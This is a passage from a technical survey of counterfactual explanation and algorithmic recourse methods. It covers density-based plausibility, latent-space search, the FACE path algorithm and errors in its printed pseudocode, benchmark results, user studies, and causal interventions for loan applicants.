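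Williams and colleagues altered a picture of a bag until a classifier was 99% certain that it was a T-shirt. With Euclidean distance, the result was a bag with a noisy outline of sleeves, but when the distance accounted for the data, the result had clear sleeves.

### Penalties and thresholds on density

The most direct remedy is to estimate how common each kind of case is and rule out the rare ones. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, credit Artelt and Hammer (2020) with this version:

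$$\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')+\lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(x'\mid y')\ge\delta$$

Here $\ell$ penalises missing the desired prediction $y'$, and $p(x'\mid y')$ is the estimated density at $x'$ among cases with that outcome. Furman and colleagues replace the strict threshold $\delta$ with a penalty, $\max(\delta-p(x'\mid y'),\,0)$, which is zero when the density is at least $\delta$ and grows as the density falls below it.

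Suppose the loan applicant's age is fixed. Her nearest approved case has an income of 48 and a debt of 10, at a distance of 1.8. Another has an income of 40 and a debt of 6, at a distance of 2. Suppose also that the density of approved customers is 0.001 at the first case and 0.004 at the second, because few 30-year-olds earn 48. Requiring a density of at least 0.003 rules out the first case. Alternatively, a penalty of 1,000 times the shortfall from 0.003 adds 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 to the first case's distance, raising it to 3.8. Either way, the search selects the second case, which is slightly more distant but more common.

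Choosing $\delta$ means judging how unusual a suggestion may be. Furman and colleagues set it at the first quartile of the densities in the training data, so a quarter of the real cases would fail the test.

Williams and colleagues built the density into the distance, so that the search centres on a point between the starting case and the average of the data. They tested this distance on HELOC, using the method of Wachter and colleagues, and looked at the five real cases nearest to each counterfactual. The share of these neighbours with the desired outcome rose from 11% to 19%, and the counterfactuals moved only slightly farther from the starting cases. *PAR* (2026) instead maximises plausibility and treats the other requirements as constraints.

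### Searching a latent space

Another approach is to use a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, and search only among the cases it produces. A variational autoencoder has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses a case into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder that turns a code back into a case. After training on real data, the decoder tends to produce cases that resemble that data, so a small change to the code should give a different but still realistic case.

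Joshi and colleagues' method, REVISE, encodes the starting case and then adjusts the code $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr)$$

where $G$ is the decoder, 1 is the desired prediction and $c$ is a distance. It stops once the decoded case gets that prediction. C-CHVAE, from *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019), needs no gradients, so it works on a black box. As *TABCF* (2024) describes it, the method samples codes in a growing sphere around the original code until a decoded case meets the requirements. It holds protected features fixed.

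Counterfactuals that stay close to the data can be far from the person's actual case. In Williams and colleagues' tests on the HELOC dataset, almost all the nearest neighbours of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals had the desired outcome, compared with 11% for the method of Wachter and colleagues. But C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were about 22 times as far from the starting cases.

A decoder can also produce impossible cases. For the client with the payment of 80, REVISE returned a latest bill of 2,060 but a largest bill over six months of only 1,549. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and suggest searching over the original features, with explicit constraints and a penalty for cases far from the data.

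### Connection to correctly classified cases

Laugel and colleagues set a different requirement. They call a counterfactual $x'$ *justified* if a continuous path $h$ connects it to a training case $a$ that the model classifies correctly, with the same prediction all the way along:

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=x',\qquad f(h(t))=f(x')\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1]$$

This excludes isolated pockets like the one in the iris model. Nobody can check every point on a continuous path, so the method uses a chain of sampled points, each within a small distance of the next. The points on the chain only need to share a prediction and do not have to be realistic, whereas FACE looks for a route through the data.

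Laugel and colleagues measured how common unjustified counterfactuals are by sampling points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They then took the points whose prediction differed from the test case's and tried to connect them to the training data. Across five combinations of model and dataset, between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81% came from a random forest trained on recidivism data, where an average of 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

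The risk was smaller in practice. Three search methods were run on the test cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the recidivism data, 94% to 98% of the results were justified, but on the iris data the figure fell as low as 63%.

A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. A linear model has no isolated pockets, because a straight line between two approved cases never leaves the approved side. Under the bank's formula, the 105-year-old with no income and a debt of 31 is therefore justified as long as the bank has correctly approved at least one person. Laugel and colleagues also report early signs that adversarial examples count as justified.

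### Combining plausibility with feasibility

Two methods from 2026 pursue plausibility and feasibility together. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, train a variational autoencoder to turn each person's case directly into a counterfactual. Training minimises a weighted sum of seven penalties:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{distance}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{validity}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{rules}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{causal}}+\lambda_5L_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_6L_{\text{LOF}}+L_{\text{KL}}$$

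Experts supply the rules, while the causal term uses relations between features that an algorithm estimated from the data. Sparsity is the number of features changed, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the distribution of latent codes regular. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the point is ordinary, and a much higher value means it is an outlier.

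FCx has separate penalties for feasibility and plausibility but adds them together, so the network can produce a case that breaks a rule if doing so reduces the other penalties enough. Only immutable features are guaranteed to follow the rules, because the program copies them from the original case.

In the experiments, all of FCx's suggestions got the desired prediction. Its "feasibility score" is the share of suggestions that obey one stated rule. On the census data, with the rule that age cannot fall, FCx scored 74.9%, compared with 7.3% for REVISE and 11.7% for a random-search version of DiCE. A second version, trained on the rule that more education requires a higher age, scored 82.9%. Scores on the other three datasets ranged from 84.3% to 94.6%. In the first test, about a quarter of FCx's suggestions still made people younger. An integer program can rule out such suggestions completely.

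The evidence on plausibility is weaker. FCx's average LOF was close to 1 on three of the four datasets, but the calculation compares the generated cases with one another, not with real people. A network whose suggestions all fell in one unrealistic region could also score well.

Sabu and colleagues separate the two properties more cleanly. They first estimate $p^+$, the distribution of people with favourable outcomes, and then reweight it for each applicant:

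$$\tilde p(x'\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p^+(x')\,\exp\bigl(-\alpha\lVert x'-x\rVert_1-\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_0\bigr)$$

The first norm is the total size of the changes, the second is the number of features changed, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is called a tractable recourse distribution. It is tractable because $p^+$ is represented as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that allows exact calculation.

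The loan applicant's two options have the same densities and distances as before. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the case with income 40 and debt 6 comes up about 3.3 times as often as the one with income 48, because its density is four times as high and it is only slightly farther away. Setting $\beta$ to 1.5 reverses the preference, since the case with income 48 requires only one change.

Here the program keeps only feasible draws but treats plausibility as a preference. It then groups the remaining draws and returns one from each group.

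Sabu and colleagues compared their method with DiCE and two integer programs, LiCE and MIO. LiCE takes density into account, and MIO is the same program without density. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of the feasible suggestions. Lower values mean more plausible suggestions, and each point lower means that the density is about 2.7 times as high.

| Method | Census data | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
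|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 26.3 | 36.9 | 12.8 |
| MIO | 19.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 |
| LiCE | 12.1 | 22.4 | 10.9 |
| Tractable recourse distributions | 14.2 | 19.5 | 9.7 |

(DiCE's figure for German credit rests on a single person, the only one for whom it found a feasible suggestion.)

LiCE did best on the census data, but its ten suggestions per person nearly always changed the same features. The new method offered an average of 1.8 to 3.4 distinct combinations of features, depending on the dataset, and found a feasible suggestion for everyone tested. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Sabu and colleagues measured plausibility with the same estimate of $p^+$ that they used to generate its suggestions.

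### When typical cases are a poor guide

Joshi and colleagues argue that the data distribution implicitly captures what is difficult for people in a given client's circumstances. But data collected at one moment show how many people are in each situation, not who can move from one to another. A trainee surgeon who earns 30 may soon earn 80, even if hardly anyone else her age does. A density threshold could reject the change she is most likely to make and suggest a common profile she cannot reach.

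Requiring high density can also reproduce past exclusion. Suppose one group makes up 50% of a bank's past approvals and another makes up only 2%, because the bank used to turn away applicants from the second group. A profile that is equally typical within each group then has one twenty-fifth of the density in the smaller group. A single density threshold could reject every suggestion for members of that group, even suggestions the current model would approve.

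One reply is to compare people only with others who share their fixed features. Tractable recourse distributions do this. Once the program fixes an applicant's group, the group's rarity lowers the weight of all her options equally, so their relative weights don't change. Past exclusion can still affect the recommendations, however. If the bank approved members of the smaller group only when they had very high incomes, high incomes will look typical of successful applicants from that group, and the method will tend to recommend a higher income than the model requires.

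Another argument for density is that a prediction based on few cases is less trustworthy, whatever the reason they are scarce. That is a good reason to warn an applicant, but not to hide an option that the deployed model would accept. A lender could use density to rank suggestions instead of excluding them, and show the closest feasible case alongside a more typical one.

*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) proposes judging plausibility from records that follow people over time, which would help with the trainee surgeon. These records show which changes people have made, but they can understate what people could have done if lenders had treated them fairly.

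### Tests with users

Plausible counterfactuals might also be easier to learn from. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with an online game about feeding a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose how many leaves of each of five plants to serve, and a decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. One plant helped, but only in certain combinations with two others. After every second round, players saw counterfactuals showing what they could have served for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw "plausible" ones, which had to be cases from the training data.

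Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to work better. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74 after quality checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group ended up with larger packs, and the difference was significant in the last two rounds. The groups did not differ significantly in decision speed, in identifying which plants mattered, or in how useful they found the feedback. In a companion study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players who received counterfactuals did better than those who received no explanation.

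The result is good evidence that smaller changes can be easier to learn from, but weak evidence about realism. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the training data were a sample of it, so combinations missing from the training data were just as realistic as those in it. The restriction therefore made the counterfactuals more distant without ruling out any impossible ones. Players also had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, whereas loan applicants know a good deal about jobs and debts.

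Later studies have looked at preferences and satisfaction instead of learning, and no method has been consistently preferred. Williams and colleagues asked people to choose the more satisfying of two explanations from DiCE, FACE and their own method, which follows the data more closely than DiCE but less closely than FACE. They expected people to prefer plausible explanations. No method had a significant advantage in 430 comparisons on German credit data or 573 on census data. In 481 comparisons on synthetic lung-cancer data, people preferred DiCE to FACE, the most plausible of the three. Some participants chose explanations with more changes because they seemed more detailed, contrary to the usual assumption that shorter explanations are better.

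The closest counterfactual is also not always the one people prefer. In a pilot with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the two matched in only 63.81% of cases.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Overall, neither distance from the starting case nor distance from the training data correlated with the combined ratings more strongly than 0.1. For mushrooms, however, both distances had moderate to strong correlations with some ratings. With at most 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only large effects. All the counterfactuals also came from one method that pulls suggestions towards typical cases, so participants may have seen few implausible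 ones.

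## FACE: finding a path of small steps through the data

A counterfactual can describe an ordinary customer whom the applicant has no way to become. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary. Many people earn the higher salary, but these applicants would probably have to learn new skills first. FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) therefore looks for a target that the person can reach through a chain of small steps, each from one real case in the data to a similar one.

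The argument for FACE starts from a drawing of a refused case and four possible counterfactuals, all of which get the desired prediction:

- A is the closest to the refused case, but has few data points around it.
- B is also in a sparse region, although the model is more confident about it.
- C is in a dense region and the model is confident about it, but it has no dense route to the refused case.
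- D is like C but farther away, and a continuous band of data points connects it to the refused case.

A threshold on the density of the end point would rule out A and B, and C would then be selected because it is closer than D. FACE selects D because it treats a gap in the data as an obstacle, assuming that a change is hard to make if hardly anyone is partway through it.

Poyiadzi and colleagues also want the model to be confident about the target. If a bank approves someone based on an uncertain prediction, she may default on the loan, which could leave her worse off than if she had been refused. This is a good reason for a safety margin if the model's confidence reflects the real risk.

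### Measuring a path by length and density

To prefer D to C, FACE needs a measure of path length that charges more for sparse regions. It uses one from the theory of graphs built on random data points, which Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, set out:

$$D_f(\gamma)=\int f\bigl(p(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,|\gamma'(t)|\,dt$$

Here $\gamma$ is a path, $p$ is the density of the data, and $|\gamma'(t)|\,dt$ is the length of a tiny piece of the path. The function $f$ sets the weight per unit of length. If $f$ is always 1, the integral is the ordinary length. If $f$ falls as density rises, a stretch through sparse data adds more to the integral than a stretch of the same length through dense data.

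FACE's experiments weight distance by $f(p)=-\log p$, where $p$ is the density. Suppose an approved case lies 3 units from the starting case, across a region with density 0.01. A direct jump has a weighted length of 3 × 4.61 = 13.8. A 4.5-unit detour through a region with density 0.3 has a weighted length of 4.5 × 1.20 = 5.4. FACE selects the detour, even though it is 50% longer in unweighted distance.

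Nobody can compute the integral for every possible path, so FACE considers only paths made of straight lines between data points. It treats the data as a graph, with a node for each data point and an edge between points that are close enough for a single step. FACE can build the graph in three ways.

**Kernel density.** A kernel density estimate places a small bump over each data point and adds the bumps up. FACE joins two points if they are at most $\epsilon$ apart, and gives the edge the weight

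$$w_{ij}=f\!\left(\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\right)\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

which is the price at the midpoint times the length of the step. The midpoint is a fair stand-in for the whole step only if the step is short, because a long one could cross two gaps and still have its midpoint in a crowd. *PAR* objects that kernel density estimates scale poorly to many features and handle categories badly.

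**Nearest neighbours.** This version joins each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and infers the density from how far apart they are. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $L$ has volume $\eta_d L^d$, where $\eta_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the ball holds $k$ of the $N$ data points, the density inside is about $k/(N\eta_d L^d)$. An edge of length $L$ therefore gets the weight

$$w_{ij}=f\!\left(\frac{k}{N\,\eta_d\,L^d}\right)L$$

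The formula in the FACE paper divides by $L$, which is correct only for a single feature. Alamgir and von Luxburg give the general version, which divides by $L^d$. Their proof that path lengths on the graph approach the integral assumes that $f$ increases with density, whereas FACE requires it to decrease. With a decreasing $f$, the path with the lowest total weight tends to use very short edges between points that are close together by chance, and the length of such an edge is a poor guide to the density around it.

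**Epsilon graph.** This version joins all pairs at most $\epsilon$ apart and also avoids estimating the density. The printed weight is $f(\epsilon^d/L)\,L$.

### Running the search

The user chooses a minimum confidence $t_p$ and a minimum density $t_d$. Every data point that meets both is a candidate target. The user can also supply a *conditions function*, which takes two data points and returns true if a person could move from the first to the second. It can keep immutable features fixed and enforce one-way rules, although one-way rules require directed edges.

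FACE then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The algorithm gives the starting case a total weight of zero. At each stage it takes the unvisited point with the lowest total so far, makes that total final, and checks whether going through this point gives its neighbours a lower total. If the detour in the example consists of three steps of 1.5, each has a weight of 1.8, and the totals become final at 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4. The first candidate whose total becomes final has the lowest total of all the candidates. Its path gives the person a series of intermediate profiles to aim for.

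For a graph with $|V|$ points and $|E|$ edges, one search takes time proportional to $|E|+|V|\log|V|$. Poyiadzi and colleagues multiply this by the number of candidates, but that is unnecessary because a single run from the starting case finds the shortest path to every point. Building the graph takes more computation, because it requires comparing every pair of points, or about 5 billion pairs for 100,000 points. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, put the memory needed for a graph of that size at nearly 80 gigabytes. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest using a sample of the data, which makes the search faster but the counterfactuals less accurate.

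A bank could build one graph with the rules that hold for everyone and adapt it to each applicant. If an applicant is unwilling to get divorced, the program deletes the edges that involve a divorce. If she considers changing jobs twice as hard as changing her marital status, the program has to build a new graph, because her costs change the edge weights.

Checking each step separately is enough for rules such as "sex stays the same" or "age never falls", because if every step obeys them, the whole path does too. It is not enough for a limit on the total change. If the loan applicant can raise her income by at most 10, a rule that no single step may add more than 10 would still let her go from 30 to 39 and then to 48. To enforce the limit, the program must delete every data point outside her reachable set before it starts.

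### The original experiments

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial dataset with two features and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. On the artificial data, they started each of the three versions with strict settings and relaxed them until it found a counterfactual. The nearest-neighbour version found nothing with 2 neighbours and a maximum step of 0.25. It found a counterfactual they considered good with 4 neighbours and a maximum step of 0.35, and one they considered bad with 10 neighbours and a maximum step of 0.80. The other two versions followed the same pattern.

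So the quality of the result depends heavily on the settings, which the researchers chose here by looking at a plot. Data with 20 features can't be plotted this way, and the paper gives no other method for telling when the settings are too loose.

On MNIST, FACE found a path from each of two images of a zero to an image of an eight. The paths pass through real images, most of them zeros that look increasingly like an eight. The sequences look smooth, but they are weak evidence about advice to people, because no one has to carry out the changes in an image. The paper reports no user study and no data on people changing over time. Poyiadzi and colleagues left to future work how well FACE's suggestions match real changes.

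### Errors in the printed method

The pseudocode combines the distance test and the conditions function wrongly. In Poyiadzi and colleagues' version, the program leaves out an edge only if the two points are too far apart *and* the move is permitted. In all other cases it adds one:

| Pair of points | Edge under the printed rule | Edge under the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Close, move permitted | Yes | Yes |
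| Close, move forbidden | Yes | No |
| Far apart, move permitted | No | No |
| Far apart, move forbidden | Yes | No |

A program that followed the printed rule could connect a man of 60 directly to a very different woman of 25. The paper's text makes clear that forbidden edges should be absent, so the error is only in the pseudocode. The correct rule adds an edge only if the points are close and the move is permitted.

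Using $-\log$ of the density as the weight per unit of length causes a harder problem. The pseudocode expects densities between 0 and 1, the range of a probability, but a density can be any non-negative number. If the data spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, the density there is 10, and the weight is −2.3 per unit of length. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that an extra step never lowers the total. With a negative edge, a path could go back and forth along it and lower its total each time, so no path would have the lowest total. Negative weights are likely in practice because researchers often rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. The average density over the whole space is then exactly 1, so the density must exceed 1 somewhere unless the data are perfectly even. The epsilon graph has the same problem, because its printed weight is negative for any step shorter than $\epsilon^d$.

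Even when all the weights are positive, the choice of path can depend on the units. Suppose the earlier example had three features and an analyst measured each in units one-tenth the size. Every length becomes 10 times as large and every density one-thousandth as large. The direct jump now has a total weight of 30 × 11.51 = 345 and the detour 45 × 8.11 = 365, so FACE chooses the jump, although nothing about the people has changed. Dividing every density by the highest one would fix both problems, but steps through the most crowded region would then have weights close to zero.

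### What a path through the data can miss

Every target that FACE returns is an existing data point, so someone has had that exact combination of features. A density penalty cannot guarantee this. But the loan applicant needs an income of 48 with her current debt, and if the nearest approved customer on the graph earns 55 and owes 7, FACE's recommendation will require more change than she needs. A strict confidence threshold adds to the excess, because her path may pass through cases that the bank would already approve. The explanation also reveals one customer's record to another, and each step along the path reveals one more.

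Missing data points can hide real options. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas et al., 2024), which uses similar graphs to compare groups of people, points out that a counterfactual can count as feasible only if it lies in the same connected part of the graph as the starting case. Strict rules split the graph into many such parts. If nobody may change sex, there are at least two, and each further immutable feature divides them again, until some applicants have hardly any neighbours. When FACE finds no path for these applicants, the cause may be missing data, so the result does not prove that they have no recourse.

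The most basic objection to FACE is that people may not be able to follow a dense route. The bank may have 30-year-old customers at every income from 30 to 48, which makes a dense route for the loan applicant. But these customers may be care workers, teachers and engineers whose pay has never changed much. The density of a route is also the same in both directions, so without extra rules FACE rates a rise from 30 to 48 and a fall from 48 to 30 as equally easy.

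A gap in the data is not good evidence that a change is difficult either, because data from a single moment undercount situations that people pass through quickly. Suppose everyone in a profession spends ten years on one salary and a month on an interim rate before moving to a higher salary. Fewer than 1% of records will show the interim rate, so FACE would treat it as a gap and might recommend a longer path around it.

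### How FACE has scored in benchmarks

In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) compared 11 methods, including nearest-neighbour and epsilon versions of FACE. The table gives some of their results for a neural network. "Neighbour support" is the share of the five data points nearest to each counterfactual that also get the desired prediction. "Needless changes" is the average number of changed features that could go back to their original values without losing that prediction. "Fixed features changed" counts changes to features that should have stayed the same (age, sex and race in the census data, and age in Give Me Some Credit).

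| Dataset | Method | Neighbour support | Needless changes | Fixed features changed | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | FACE (epsilon) | 0.65 | 5.19 | 1.45 | 4.36 |
| Census | DiCE | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Census | REVISE | 0.20 | 8.65 | 1.33 | 8.33 |
| Give Me Some Credit | FACE (epsilon) | 0.99 | 8.06 | 0.99 | 19.44 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
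| Give Me Some Credit | REVISE | 1.00 | 9.50 | 0.97 | 4.56 |

FACE nearly always found a counterfactual, but it did not clearly lead on neighbour support. On the census data, DiCE scored slightly higher on that measure, even though it doesn't consider density. FACE makes needless changes because it returns whole records, and two real people usually differ in many ways that don't matter to the model.

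The worst figure is the 0.99 for fixed features on Give Me Some Credit. Age was the only fixed feature there, so almost every suggestion changed the person's age. FACE can rule out such changes with a conditions function, but CARLA's version could hold only yes-or-no features fixed. On the census data, age can account for at most 1 of the average 1.45 changes to fixed features, so sex or race must often have changed too, even though both were yes-or-no features. Anyone who uses this code for recourse should check that it enforces the rules.

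Williams and colleagues later used CARLA's software on four datasets. FACE's neighbour support ranged from 0.61 on the census data to 0.99 on Give Me Some Credit, and on every dataset it was well above that of DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues. FACE's suggestions were also much farther from the starting case, about 15 times as far as those of the Wachter method on HELOC. On the census data, C-CHVAE, which searches a latent space, did better than FACE on both measures, with a neighbour support of 1.00 and less than a tenth of the distance.

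The results of these comparisons depend on the set-up. DiCE's neighbour support on the census data was 0.71 in the original benchmark but 0.14 in the later study, which tuned every method to stay as close as possible to the starting case. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, criticise CARLA for not fixing the models, data preparation and constraints. Their own benchmark fixes all three for 14 methods on 18 datasets, but it does not include FACE.

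A larger problem is that these measures assess only the end point, and not whether the route to it is dense, let alone whether a person could follow it. They therefore can't show whether D is a better choice than C, which is the main claim made for FACE. Williams and colleagues' survey of people's preferences has the same limitation, since participants judged suggested profiles and not the routes to them.

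### Newer methods for paths and sequences

Valero-Leal and colleagues measured the path with DAACE, a method that keeps FACE's integral but does not require the path to go through data points. DAACE first learns the density, then searches the whole feature space for a path of one or more straight segments. It minimises the path's cost with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best paths so far. It uses the same kinds of threshold as FACE, but the counterfactual it returns is not an existing person's record.

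They compared the two methods on 15 synthetic datasets with known densities, generating 5,400 counterfactuals with each. DAACE's paths had significantly lower costs than FACE's, even when FACE used the true density and DAACE had to estimate it. Some advantage was to be expected because FACE could choose only among 1,000 data points, while DAACE could choose any point. BayesACE, a version with a more transparent density model, had no significant overall advantage over FACE with a learned density. It did better than FACE when the penalty for sparse regions was low and worse when the penalty was high. The epsilon version of FACE did worse under almost all settings than the method of Wachter and colleagues, which ignores density. However, the researchers had removed FACE's limit on step length to make the comparison with DAACE fairer, and this may have hurt the epsilon version.

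The best paths were also simpler than FACE's drawing suggests. A single bend was usually enough, and with the lowest penalty a straight line was best. This suggests that gaps requiring a long detour were uncommon in these datasets. Valero-Leal and colleagues' measure of a path's "actionability" depends only on length and density, so it doesn't account for what a person can do.

They also applied BayesACE to environmental data on 3,142 US counties, looking for ways to raise each county's quality rating by two categories out of seven. The data combine indicators from 2006 to 2010 into one record per county, so this test could not show whether any county had followed such a path.

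Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, replace density with the model's uncertainty. (Sokol is also one of FACE's creators.) They train 20 neural networks on the same task and measure how much the predictions disagree. Disagreement suggests that there were too few data to settle the answer. They define a path as feasible if this uncertainty is close to zero around every step. This avoids a separate density estimate, but some models make confident predictions even where they have no data. A linear model, for example, becomes more certain the farther a case is from its decision boundary. Their method returns a single counterfactual, and they leave a full treatment of paths for later. In their tests on nine datasets, a version that combined uncertainty with distance only sometimes matched FACE's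 plausibility. FACE has a built-in advantage on that measure because it returns real cases.

Changing how path length is measured can also defeat FACE's purpose of keeping paths in dense regions. Fragkathoulas and colleagues allow a path's length to be its number of steps. On a nearest-neighbour graph, minimising this number would favour sparse regions, because neighbours there are farther apart and each step covers more distance. Alamgir and von Luxburg proved that such paths even make large detours to avoid dense regions.

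Other methods plan a sequence of actions instead of finding a chain of similar people. For example, the loan applicant might borrow 5 for a course, take a better-paid job and then pay off debt. The first action lowers her score from −0.9 to −1.4, and the data may not include a customer who is halfway through the same plan. FACE can't find this plan if the intermediate cases are missing, but a planner given the effects of each action still can.

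People may also carry out only part of a suggestion and then need new advice. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) describes research on this situation, called "iterative partial fulfilment". FACE could handle it fairly easily by adding the person's new position to the stored graph and running one more search, as long as the bank's model had not changed in the meantime.

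## Accounting for the effects one change has on other features

If the loan applicant earns more, she will probably use some of the money to pay off debt. A counterfactual search that changes only her income ignores this, so it recommends a higher income than she needs. The rules in an action set can cover cases where changing one feature always changes another by a known amount. Most effects are less regular, and working them out for a particular person requires a causal model.

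### Editing a feature and acting in the world

A structural causal model has one equation for each feature. The equation computes the feature from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Suppose the equations for the applicant's income and debt are

$$\text{income}:=U_{\text{income}},\qquad \text{debt}:=16-0.25\times\text{income}+U_{\text{debt}}$$

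The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse, so if a relative pays off her debt, her income stays the same. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Here it has one arrow, from income to debt.

Acting on a feature replaces its equation with a chosen value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a farmer's sprinkler, whose running time depends on the season. Past days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes come mostly from certain seasons, so the slipperiness of the pavement on those days reflects the rain in those seasons as well as the sprinkler. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the season no longer affects the running time. Slipperiness $s$ has the distribution $p(s\mid d)$ when the farmer observes a running time $d$, and $p(s\mid do(d))$ when the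 farmer sets it.

Bank records have the same problem. Customers with higher incomes may owe less partly because they come from wealthier families. Family wealth would then be a hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause of both income and debt. Comparing high and low earners would therefore exaggerate how much debt the applicant would clear by earning more.

### Recourse as the cheapest intervention

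Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replaced the search for the nearest approved case with a search for the cheapest set of actions:

$$A^*=\arg\min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y',\quad x'=S_A\bigl(S^{-1}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is a set of permitted actions, and $S$ is the set of structural equations, which turn background terms into features. $S^{-1}$ recovers the background terms from the features, and $S_A$ is the set of equations after the actions have replaced some of them. Computing $x'$ takes three steps:

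1. *Abduction* finds the person's background terms. The debt equation gives 16 − 7.5 = 8.5 for an income of 30, but the applicant owes 10, so her background term is 1.5.
2. *Action* replaces the equations for the features she acts on. To test an income of 42, the program sets income := 42.
3. *Prediction* computes the other features from the new equations and the old background terms. Her debt becomes 16 − 10.5 + 1.5 = 7.

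Her new score is 2.1 − 0.7 + 1.8 − 3.2 = 0, so she gets the loan. A raise of 12 is enough, whereas the search that treated the features as independent returned a raise of 18.

When background terms are simply added on, as here, the steps reduce to a short formula. A feature that the person acts on becomes $x_j+\delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the change she makes. Any other feature becomes

$$x'_j=x_j+m_j(\text{pa}'_j)-m_j(\text{pa}_j)$$

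where $m_j$ is the feature's equation without its background term, and $\text{pa}_j$ and $\text{pa}'_j$ are the values of its direct causes before and after the action. For debt this is 10 + 5.5 − 8.5 = 7. The 16 cancels out, so only the slope of 0.25 matters.

The approved case with income 42 and debt 7 is 1.95 spreads from the applicant, farther than the case with income 48 and debt 10, which is 1.8 spreads away. But she can reach the farther case by raising her income by only 1.2 spreads, because her debt falls as a result. A search that minimises distance would miss this option.

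Ignoring these effects can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe a team choosing a site for a rice paddy, where every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C. If a counterfactual assumes higher ground at the same temperature, following it may not raise the yield at all. They prove that changing only the features that differ in a counterfactual in general produces that counterfactual only if those features affect no others. Otherwise the person must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible.

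Before the search starts, the analyst also has to decide whether an action realistically overrides a feature's usual causes or adds to them. Karimi and colleagues call the first a structural intervention and the second an additive intervention. Suppose the applicant pays 2 off her debt from savings. If this fixes her debt at 8 whatever she earns, she needs a raise of 14. If she also keeps paying off debt as her income grows, a raise of 9.3 is enough.

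Some features, such as a credit score, can change only as a result of other actions, so a program should forbid direct action on them but still allow their values to change. For a truly immutable feature, the program must also forbid action on all of its causes.

Karimi and colleagues tested their method on four features from the German credit data: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. They drew the graph themselves and fitted the equations by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man seeking $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual changed his age to 38. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual. Across 50 people who were refused credit, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort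 than the easiest intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

The paper also proves that the least demanding intervention never takes more effort than a permitted set of actions taken from a working counterfactual, so the direction of this result was guaranteed. The experiment measures how much effort is saved, assuming the fitted equations are correct. Nobody checked whether asking for a smaller loan would really shorten the repayment period by that much.

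### Adding causal relations to other generators

*Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space* (Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2022) presents CEILS, a method that reuses existing counterfactual generators. The user supplies a causal graph, and the program fits a neural network that predicts each feature from its causes. The prediction errors serve as background terms. An ordinary counterfactual generator then searches over these terms instead of the features, and the fitted network converts the result back into feature values. If the generator adds 12 to the applicant's income term, the network also lowers her debt to 7.

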